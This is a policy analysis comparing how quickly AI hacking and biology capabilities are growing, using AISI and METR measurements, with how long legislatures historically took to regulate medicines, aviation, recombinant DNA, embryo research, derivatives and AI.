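AISI measures progress in hacking with a "time horizon". It estimates how long each of its test tasks would take a human expert, and finds the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. These are narrow exercises, such as finding and exploiting one weakness, and are much simpler than attacking a company network.

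In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI said in May that it could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

Other groups have measured similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, put the doubling time for hacking at 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR, a research non-profit, applies the same method to software engineering, and AISI calculated from METR's data a doubling time of 4.2 months for models released since late 2024.

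Small differences between these estimates become large over the life of a US Congress:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, AISI in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| Hacking, AISI in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| Software, METR's data since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 53 times |

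A legislator who relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have expected models to handle tasks eight times as long after two years. Three months later, the same calculation gave 34 times as long. The estimate was right that models would handle longer tasks, which was reason enough to prepare, but the figures were too unstable to support a date in a statute.

The February estimate changes little if AISI leaves out any one model, with the doubling time staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The choice of tasks is a more serious weakness. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has timed few humans on these six. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, which understates what recent models can do.

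Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. METR has a similar problem, and warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A test with a ceiling can show that a model has passed a known level, but not by how much. Testers may therefore know little about how capable the strongest models are, and those are the models lawmakers most need to hear about.

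AISI responded by building harder tests. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

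The forecast was wrong, though perhaps by less than it seems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and provided no human defenders, but it did so deliberately, so those conditions don't excuse the forecast. They do limit how far the result applies to real companies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

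AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability will slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable reading of the last year, but it is a weaker claim than predicting that the acceleration will continue. AISI's November 2025 estimate was also a reasonable reading of the data at the time.

### What forecasters expected

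Forecasters outside government have often underestimated AI too. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the AI experts at 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

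Events that good forecasters give a 2% chance sometimes happen, so one result proves little. But the same groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament. The institute later asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when a model would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problems. They generally did not expect this before 2030, but a model released in April 2025 had already done it. The experts were wrong about what models could already do, and a legislature might have corrected that mistake by paying someone to run the test.

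Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, will arrive have changed a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, describes a survey of AI researchers with a median forecast of 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey the year before. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the estimated time until AGI has fallen from about 50 years to about five.

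These dates depend heavily on the question asked. The survey that gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also point out that few of these forecasts have yet come due, so nobody can say which methods work. The dates are a poor guide to when a particular law is needed. A narrower question, such as whether a model will complete a certain attack by next summer, is more useful because its answer is soon known.

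Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. In 2023 Metaculus users predicted that a weaker kind of general AI would arrive around 2026. By July 2026 their median date had moved to August 2028. Warnings about danger can be premature too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A legislature that had banned text generators because of that warning would have given up a lot to prevent a small danger.

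Other warnings were better timed. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Five months later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

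It can be hard to tell how much AI contributed to an attack, so Burnham's count deserves some caution. The June warning was still right about the direction and roughly right about the timing. A statement from his office at 10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". They did advance faster than many official forecasts predicted, but the five agencies had told governments to expect trouble within months.

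### Whether experts think governments can keep up

A Policy Delphi is an anonymous survey in several rounds that explores where experts disagree about a policy. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used one to study European AI governance in mid-2024. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round, 19 the second, and 12 both. Most participants were academics, policymakers in the EU institutions, or staff of think tanks and campaign groups.

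In the first round, 81% of participants thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. Nobody called this unlikely. One participant rejected the premise, arguing that the purpose of a law is to set out values that new technologies must meet, so it does not become obsolete whenever the technology changes.

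This is modest evidence. One in seven of the people invited took part, and those who worry about regulation may have been more willing to answer. Two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second. The participants were also judging institutions over a decade that has barely begun, so nobody can check their judgments yet.

Their views on remedies may be more useful to a legislator. In the second round, participants rated what would keep the EU's AI law working as the technology changes. Enough resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84% calling them somewhat or very important, followed by power to update the rules without a new law, at 78%. Only 61% said the same of a definition of AI that avoids naming particular technologies, although drafters often rely on such definitions. The participants seem to have thought that having people who can respond to surprises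 matters more than wording the law to anticipate them.

### Warning time and preparation time

Warning time runs from the first credible sign of an ability until someone can use it to do harm. Preparation time is how long society needs to put a defence in place. A legislature has to compare the two, because six months of warning is plenty for a defence that takes two weeks but nearly useless for one that takes three years. If the defence depends on a new law, the legislature also has to subtract the time it needs to pass that law from the warning time.

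Software companies can prepare quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and other companies used a private version of Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks' lead may have been enough. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

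But a fix protects only the people who install it. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed the fix. Some old systems cannot be fixed or monitored at all, and the NCSC advises taking them offline. A hospital or power station may then have to buy replacements, which takes far longer than a few weeks.

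Biological defences usually take longer still. Leicht and Phillips-Robins mention vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and more resilient infrastructure, all of which have long lead times. The first widely used covid-19 vaccine was first authorised less than 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was exceptionally fast and relied on years of earlier research. Most vaccines take several years to develop, and it can also take years to build factories and set up systems for detecting new diseases.

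The early signs in biology have already appeared. AISI tests models on written questions for which people with doctorates or similar experience score 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. It reports that models have far surpassed the human score in biology and are catching up in chemistry. Models can also help design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, and may cut that work from weeks to days, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

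Answering questions is still very different from making a pathogen in a laboratory, and AISI says that knowledge alone is far from sufficient even for good laboratory support. The results are a reason to start now on preparations that take a long time, particularly those that would also help against natural epidemics, but they do not show that a biological attack is close.

How soon an ability reaches open-weight models also matters, because anyone can download these models and nobody can recall them. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 matched the hacking ability of frontier models released 6 to 10 months earlier. AISI later found that this gap had narrowed. It expects that open-weight models could have abilities comparable to the Astra models' in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

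This gap gives governments a second warning that is easier to interpret than a forecast, because testers can examine an ability that already exists. The gap should be long enough to repair most actively maintained software. AISI's hacking tests cannot show whether the gap in biology is similar. If it is, an open-weight model could acquire a dangerous ability before a vaccine programme started at the first sign had finished.

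Governments may also receive the first warning late. In a letter to the prime minister that it published on 30 November 2026, AISI said that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release, and that some models may never go on sale. According to Inc. Russia, AISI concluded that governments and independent researchers may learn what these models can do only after a long delay. A legislator who measures warning time from a model's public release may therefore start counting months after the capability appeared.

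AI systems that do more of the research on their successors could shorten the warning further. In the most worrying scenarios considered by IFP, an American think tank, jumps as large as Mythos would arrive every week or even every day, leaving less time to build defences. It is uncertain whether anything like this has begun. Anthropic's own tests suggest that progress sped up with its recent models, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in general ability. AISI acknowledged in its letter that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, and that many of the letter's figures came from the developers.

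## What the history of regulated industries shows

Legislatures were regulating medicines, aircraft and financial contracts long before AI, and in those fields the sequence from first warning to working rule is complete. Five dates describe each case: the technical advance, an expert warning about the advance or the law covering it, the event that prompted lawmakers to act, the statute, and the first working rule, meaning the first enforceable requirement aimed directly at the danger.

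| Case | Technical advance | Expert warning | Event | Statute | First working rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines, 1938 | September 1937: liquid sulfanilamide goes on sale | 1933: the regulator calls the 1906 law obsolete | October 1937: the liquid kills patients | 25 June 1938 | 25 June 1938: proof of safety before sale |
| US medicines, 1962 | October 1957: thalidomide goes on sale in West Germany | November 1961: doctors link it to birth defects | July 1962: US newspapers report the story | 10 October 1962 | February 1963: rules for drug trials |
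| US air traffic | From 1945: traffic doubles in about a decade | 1955: an official study calls the problem critical | 30 June 1956: Grand Canyon collision | 23 August 1958 | 15 June 1958: compulsory ground control on three routes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 8 March 2017: the FAA certifies it | October 2015: an inspector general criticises oversight of manufacturers | 10 March 2019: second crash | 27 December 2020 | 13 March 2019: the FAA grounds the aircraft |
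| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973: the technique becomes practical | 1973: scientists raise the hazards | February 1975: Asilomar meeting | None | 23 June 1976: NIH guidelines |
| Embryo research, Britain | July 1978: first IVF birth | July 1984: Warnock report | July 1978: the same birth | 1 November 1990 | August 1991: compulsory licences |
| Over-the-counter derivatives, US | 1981: first large currency swap | May 1998: a regulator opens a review | September 2008: financial crisis | 21 July 2010 | March 2013: compulsory clearing |

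The intervals are approximate because some of the dates are debatable. Air traffic grew gradually, so 1945 is only a convenient starting point. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, recommended regulating derivatives dealers in 1994, four years before the warning in the table.

| Case | Advance to statute | Warning to statute | Event to statute | Event to first working rule |
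|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines, 1938 | 9 months | 5 years | 8 months | 8 months |
| US medicines, 1962 | 5 years | 11 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| US air traffic | 13 years | 3 years | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 11 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 3 years 10 months | 5 years 2 months | 1 year 10 months | 3 days |
| Recombinant DNA, US | No statute | No statute | No statute | 1 year 4 months |
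| Embryo research, Britain | 12 years 3 months | 6 years 3 months | 12 years 3 months | 13 years |
| Over-the-counter derivatives, US | 29 years | 12 years 2 months | 1 year 10 months | 4 years 6 months |

In all five cases that involved a disaster, Congress passed a law within 26 months of the disaster. Responses to expert warnings usually took much longer. The exception is thalidomide, where the warning reported harm that had already happened. In both aviation cases, the first working rule came before the statute because an agency already had the power to issue it.

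### Medicines: a bill waiting for a disaster

In 1933, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a complete revision of the 1906 drug law. A bill reached the Senate that year and began a five-year legislative battle, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. By 1937, the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments, but Congress still had not passed it.

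*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company made a poisonous liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug that patients had safely taken as tablets and powder. After a salesman reported demand for a liquid, the company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested whether it was toxic, and the law did not require anyone to.

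When patients died, the FDA could seize the product only because of its name. The word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol. It didn't, so the FDA could charge the manufacturer, Massengill, with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons, and those 6 gallons killed more than 100 people.

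President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports. Congress moved that quickly largely because a bill was already pending. But the pending bill did not require companies to prove a new drug safe before selling it. Lawmakers added that requirement after the deaths, and it is the part of the law that would have prevented them.

That requirement helped protect the United States from the next drug disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An American company applied to sell it, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the safety evidence was poor.

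The law still had large gaps. Companies could sell a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, and the FDA had little control over drug trials. The company had already given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 US births to thalidomide. About 20,000 US patients had taken the drug by 1962, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

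Congress again had a bill ready. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought drugs were overpriced and misleadingly advertised. After the scandal, he reintroduced his bill with safety provisions the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed it unanimously.

The best-known part of the 1962 law requires companies to prove that a drug works. That was a sensible reform, but thalidomide worked as a sedative, and its problem was safety. A crisis can get a prepared bill passed even when the bill addresses a somewhat different problem, so it matters a lot who has prepared one. The law also took a long time to reach older medicines. It was 1966 before the FDA commissioned a review of the effectiveness of 4,000 drugs it had approved since 1938.

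### Air traffic: the missing radar

In the 1950s the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) ran US air traffic control, and the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules. Controllers had no long-range radar. Pilots flying in clear weather away from the controlled routes had to see and avoid one another.

On the morning of 30 June 1956, two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Both later reported that they were flying at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line over Arizona at 10:31. A controller in Salt Lake City had both reports by about 10:13. The rules did not require the controller to warn aircraft outside controlled airspace, and nobody warned them. The airliners collided over the Grand Canyon at about 10:31, killing all 128 people on board.

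The 1956 Grand Canyon collision probably surprised few experts. An official study had called the need for better air traffic management critical in 1955, and President Eisenhower had put Edward Curtis in charge of a plan in February 1956. Five days before the collision, a House subcommittee had opened hearings that covered air traffic control, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) historical chronology (2022). The chronology counts 65 mid-air collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, and the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* counts 80, but none of them involved two large airliners.

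After the Grand Canyon collision, Congress first responded with money. The CAA's budget for airway facilities rose from $16 million to $75 million in a year, and in November 1956 the agency ordered $9 million worth of long-range radars. In August 1957 Congress passed a short law that set up a temporary board to modernise air traffic control and asked for a plan by January 1959 for an independent aviation agency. The law was due to expire in June 1960.

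Congress moved faster after two more collisions, both between military and civilian aircraft, in April and May 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency on 21 May, the day after the second, and Eisenhower signed it on 23 August. *Air Law*, a contemporary article on the Act, credits these crashes with persuading Congress to act immediately, although Curtis had proposed the agency a year earlier.

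Meanwhile the Civil Aeronautics Board had used its existing powers. On 28 May it adopted a rule that put every aircraft on parts of three transcontinental routes under ground control between 17,000 and 22,000 feet, whatever the weather. It did not wait for the June deadline for public comments. The Board's *Positive Air Traffic Control Experiment* (1958) explained that the CAA now had the capacity to control those routes. The rule was due to lapse after a year, but the new agency renewed it in June 1959 and extended it indefinitely that September.

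To act earlier, the board needed radar and controllers. It probably did not need a new statute, because the law it relied on dated from 1938. Congress was cutting the CAA's budget in the early 1950s. Paying for radar and controllers then might have done more for safety than passing the 1958 Act a few years sooner.

### The 737 MAX: a regulator that depended on the manufacturer

By 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), founded in 1958, had decades of experience and could ground any airliner in the country. It could also delegate much of the checking of a new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing knew far more about the design of its 737 MAX than the FAA did.

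The Boeing 737 MAX had a new software system, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a fault but let the aircraft keep flying. An FAA analysis that December estimated that about 15 more would crash over the lifetime of the fleet without a repair. In March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

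After an 18-month investigation, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, which helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America. The investigators also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", a phrase quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

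Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the final report, and the head of the FAA denied that the whole certification system was broken. He had a point about delegation in general, since an agency with enough engineers to repeat all of Boeing's work would be enormously expensive, and American airliners had become very safe under a system that used it. But the FAA needed enough expertise to notice when Boeing had left out something important, and it did not notice in time with MCAS.

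In December 2020, Congress passed an aircraft certification law as part of a large spending bill. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA a say in which company employees carry out checks on its behalf. An inspector general had criticised the FAA's oversight of manufacturers in 2015, so Congress had more than three years to consider similar changes before the second crash.

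### Recombinant DNA: rules without a statute

In 1973 scientists developed a practical way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried they might create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and others publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, to set up an advisory committee and arrange a conference.

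The NIH set up the committee that October, according to the National Academies' timeline. In February 1975, participants at the conference at Asilomar, California, proposed that research continue with safeguards matched to each experiment's risk. The NIH turned this proposal into detailed guidelines in 16 months. For each type of experiment, the guidelines set a level of physical containment, such as a sealed laboratory, and of biological containment, such as a weakened microbe that could not survive outside the lab.

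The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines took effect for its own laboratories and everyone it funded on the day they were published. Other federal agencies that supported such research adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

This speed was possible because the people who understood the technique raised the alarm themselves, few laboratories were using it, and many of those depended on the NIH for money. The NIH was not a regulatory agency, so it could change its guidelines much more easily than a regulator could change formal rules. Its first major revision, completed in January 1979, relaxed many requirements. Members of Congress introduced several bills on the research in 1977, but none became law.

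It is hard to say what Asilomar prevented, though people often describe it as a success. Seven years after the first guidelines, Talbot (1983) wrote in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the risks were still hypothetical. The guidelines may have prevented an accident, or the original fear may have been exaggerated. If it was exaggerated, scientists lost some time, but they would probably have lost more under a fixed statute.

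### Embryo research in Britain: the slow success

The British government first asked a committee to study in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. In July 1984 the committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, recommended a licensing body and a ban on keeping embryos for research for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008) trace the original 1990 Act to the committee's report.

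In between, Parliament nearly passed a very different law. Enoch Powell, a member of the House of Commons, proposed a bill that would in effect have banned embryo research, and the Commons supported it by 238 to 66 in a preliminary vote in February 1985. Opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay the bill until its time ran out. The Medical Research Council (a public funding body) and the main professional body for obstetricians then set up a voluntary licensing authority. The government held a second consultation in 1986. In April 1990, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research.

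Of the seven responses to a visible event, this was the slowest, but it may also have produced one of the better laws. In *Warnock Report (1984)*, Horsey credits the committee with regulation that let medical science advance. According to an account published by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, a later parliamentary inquiry found that the 1990 Act had not kept pace with technology but that its foundations were still sound.

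The delay was tolerable because there were few clinics, most of them cooperated with the voluntary authority, and one clinic's mistake could not easily harm people elsewhere. Waiting twelve years to regulate something that could spread by itself would be much riskier.

### Derivatives: the warning that led to deregulation

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Two parties make an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In 1993, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, exempted individually negotiated swaps, a common type of derivative. According to a history of the market by Public Citizen, a consumer group, many swaps had become standardised by the mid-1990s, so they looked more like the exchange-traded contracts that the CFTC regulated.

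On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), led by Brooksley Born, asked for public comments on whether its approach to over-the-counter derivatives was still right. It cited rapid change in the market and proposed no rule (CFTC, 1998). The contracts had a total face value of $29 trillion, according to *Lessons Learned?*, a case study of the episode. The heads of the Treasury, the central bank and the securities regulator objected within hours.

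They said the request might make people doubt whether existing contracts were legal. This was a real risk, because a court might refuse to enforce a swap it considered an illegal futures contract. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes notes from an April meeting that also record a fear that the market would move to London.

That July, Born opposed a House bill that would have stopped the CFTC from acting even in a market emergency. In September, Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and banks had to rescue it. Congress still barred the CFTC temporarily from issuing new rules on these contracts. In December 2000, it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which left most of the contracts outside the CFTC's control. According to Berger's *Commodity Futures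 Modernization Act of 2000* (2022), the Act received almost no public attention.

Congress responded to the warning by weakening the regulator that gave it. *From bombs to boons*, a study of the decade before the Act, links this to a change in how people understood derivatives and financial risk. By the late 1990s many officials believed that large firms could judge the risks of their own contracts.

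How much damage this did is still disputed. *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout, 2011) argues that the 2000 Act was the main cause of the crisis. In *Statement of Gary Gensler* (2010), Gensler, then chair of the CFTC, also gave derivatives a central role but said that the crisis had many causes. Born's review would have imposed little burden and might have shown the government earlier which firms had made dangerous promises to one another, though it might not have stopped the reckless mortgage lending behind the crisis.

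Congress restored regulation of swaps in July 2010. Traders did not have to start putting common swaps through a clearing house, which guarantees payment if one side fails, until March 2013, four and a half years after the crisis began.

### Why disasters are a misleading sample

The tables make disasters look like a reliable cause of legislation, partly because a disaster that led to no legislation is much less likely to appear in a history of regulation. The Grand Canyon collision and the 1937 poisonings are famous because laws followed them.

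Even in these fields, several disasters did not lead to major new regulation. In 1937 the head of the FDA reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people years before. Cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. Neither drug's harms led Congress to pass the pending bill. The collisions of the early 1950s did not lead to a new aviation agency, and the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management was followed by a law that reduced regulation.

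Hindsight also affects which event is counted as the one that moved Congress. If it was the May 1958 collision, the interval before the Federal Aviation Act falls from 26 months to three. If the first 737 MAX crash counts instead of the second, the interval before the law that followed those crashes rises from 22 months to 26. Nobody could have known at the time which crash would lead Congress to act. The intervals fairly describe how quickly Congress moved once it had decided to, but they cannot show how likely it is to respond to the next disaster.

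Studies that include less famous events are more useful for this. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster changed policy more easily where organised experts already had proposals to promote. American earthquake specialists had such proposals, while hurricanes had less influence on policy despite doing enormous damage. The finding fits the two drug laws well, and it gives legislators a reason to draft bills before they have the votes to pass them.

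Rulemaking can be slow even when no legislature is involved. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office examined 58 significant workplace safety standards that the responsible US agency had issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The office blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and the high standard of proof that courts demanded. The three-day grounding of the 737 MAX is a poor guide to how quickly an agency normally writes a rule, because stopping one product in an emergency is much simpler than setting a permanent standard for an industry.

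The harm from regulating too early is harder to see than the harm from regulating too late. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam vehicles to four miles per hour on country roads and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead of them with a red flag. The speed limits also applied to the first motor cars until Parliament lifted them in 1896. People remember this law because it sounds absurd, but a duller rule could discourage a useful invention without anyone noticing.

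The FDA's chronology includes safety requirements that were later dropped. In 1945 Congress required government testing of every penicillin product, and it later extended the requirement to all antibiotics. The government abolished the testing in 1983 as unnecessary. In 1977 the FDA tried to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress stopped the ban and required a warning label instead, then removed the label requirement in 2000 after scientists concluded that the animal results did not apply to people.

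Even the admired 1962 drug law may have done great harm that was hard to see. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had reduced the number of genuinely new drugs each year by more than half. Critics replied that new drugs had also become rarer in other countries. Newspapers printed photographs of the children harmed by thalidomide, but nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a drug that no company developed.

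The history supports the claim that hearings, money, expert staff and draft bills were useful in several cases, even though nobody could predict the disaster. They are also easier to abandon than a ban if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The history does not establish that legislatures should generally act sooner.

### How far AI resembles these industries

The most obvious difference between AI and these industries is speed. Drugs and aircraft took years to develop, and an aircraft did not become much more capable while Congress debated it. Congress took 22 months to legislate after the second 737 MAX crash. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 26-fold in 22 months. The exact figure is uncertain, but a law that took that long would clearly apply to different models from the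 ones that prompted it.

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, while in 1937 FDA inspectors had to search houses, drugstores and in one case a grave for bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine. They recovered almost 98% of it, but more than 100 people still died. Nobody could hope to recover that share of the copies of a popular model that anyone can download.

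AI is also more general than a drug. Sulfanilamide did one kind of harm, and the FDA was clearly the agency responsible for dealing with it. The same AI model can help a hacker, give a patient bad medical advice and approve a loan, so several agencies may each see part of the problem. Derivatives seem a closer comparison than drugs, because banks, investment funds and insurers all used them and regulators disagreed about who had authority. Proposals to license AI models like medicines have to account for this difference, since a drug company asks for approval to treat a particular disease.

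Finally, private companies control much of the evidence about AI. The American Medical Association's laboratory could find the poison in the elixir once it had a sample, and simple animal tests would have exposed the danger earlier. Outsiders have no sample to test when a developer uses an AI model only in-house. The nearest case is the 737 MAX, which had a critical system that Boeing knew about but the FAA did not properly understand. The FAA at least had its own engineers and the legal power to refuse a certificate. A new AI regulator with neither would depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing.

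## How long AI laws have taken and what they missed

China's binding rules for chatbots took effect less than nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The European Union could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than three and a half years after the launch, and some duties it proposed in 2021 will not apply until December 2027.

| Rule | Starting point | Adopted | Duties apply | Interval |
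|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI | November 2022: ChatGPT | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months |
| EU, general-purpose models | November 2022: ChatGPT | June 2024 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 years 8 months, or 3 years 8 months to fines |
| California, SB 53 | November 2022: ChatGPT | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
| New York, RAISE Act | November 2022: ChatGPT | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 4 years 1 month |
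| China, human-like services | Late 2022: companion apps built on language models | 2026 | 15 July 2026 | About 3½ years |
| EU, high-risk uses | April 2021: the Commission's proposal | June 2024, postponed July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU, ban on "nudification" | June 2019: the DeepNude app | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 7 years 5 months |

The starting points are debatable. OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in June 2020, and counting from then would add almost two and a half years to the first four intervals. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers has no clear launch date and is older than the EU's proposal, so the high-risk row understates the lag.

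### The EU and general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. A program that ranked job applicants was "high-risk" and subject to strict requirements, while a spam filter was subject to almost none. The proposal had no category for a model that can do both jobs and so has no single purpose. Tekla Emborg wrote for Verfassungsblog in December 2023 that this gap had troubled negotiators until the final weeks of talks.

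General-purpose models were already known when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, though few people could have predicted ChatGPT's popularity. GPT-3 had been out for ten months. Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among member states, circulated a first clause on general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's launch. The launch turned general-purpose AI from a side issue into the main dispute. The European Parliament added duties for such models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy pressed for voluntary codes instead, but negotiators agreed on binding duties that December.

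That agreement came 12 months after ChatGPT's launch. Another 32 months passed before the Commission could fine anyone, so most of the lag came after the main political decision. Part of the lag was deliberate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by an American think tank, explains that the Act gives developers of the most capable models four broad duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Legislators left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice because the technology was new. The drafters finished the Code in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began.

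Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

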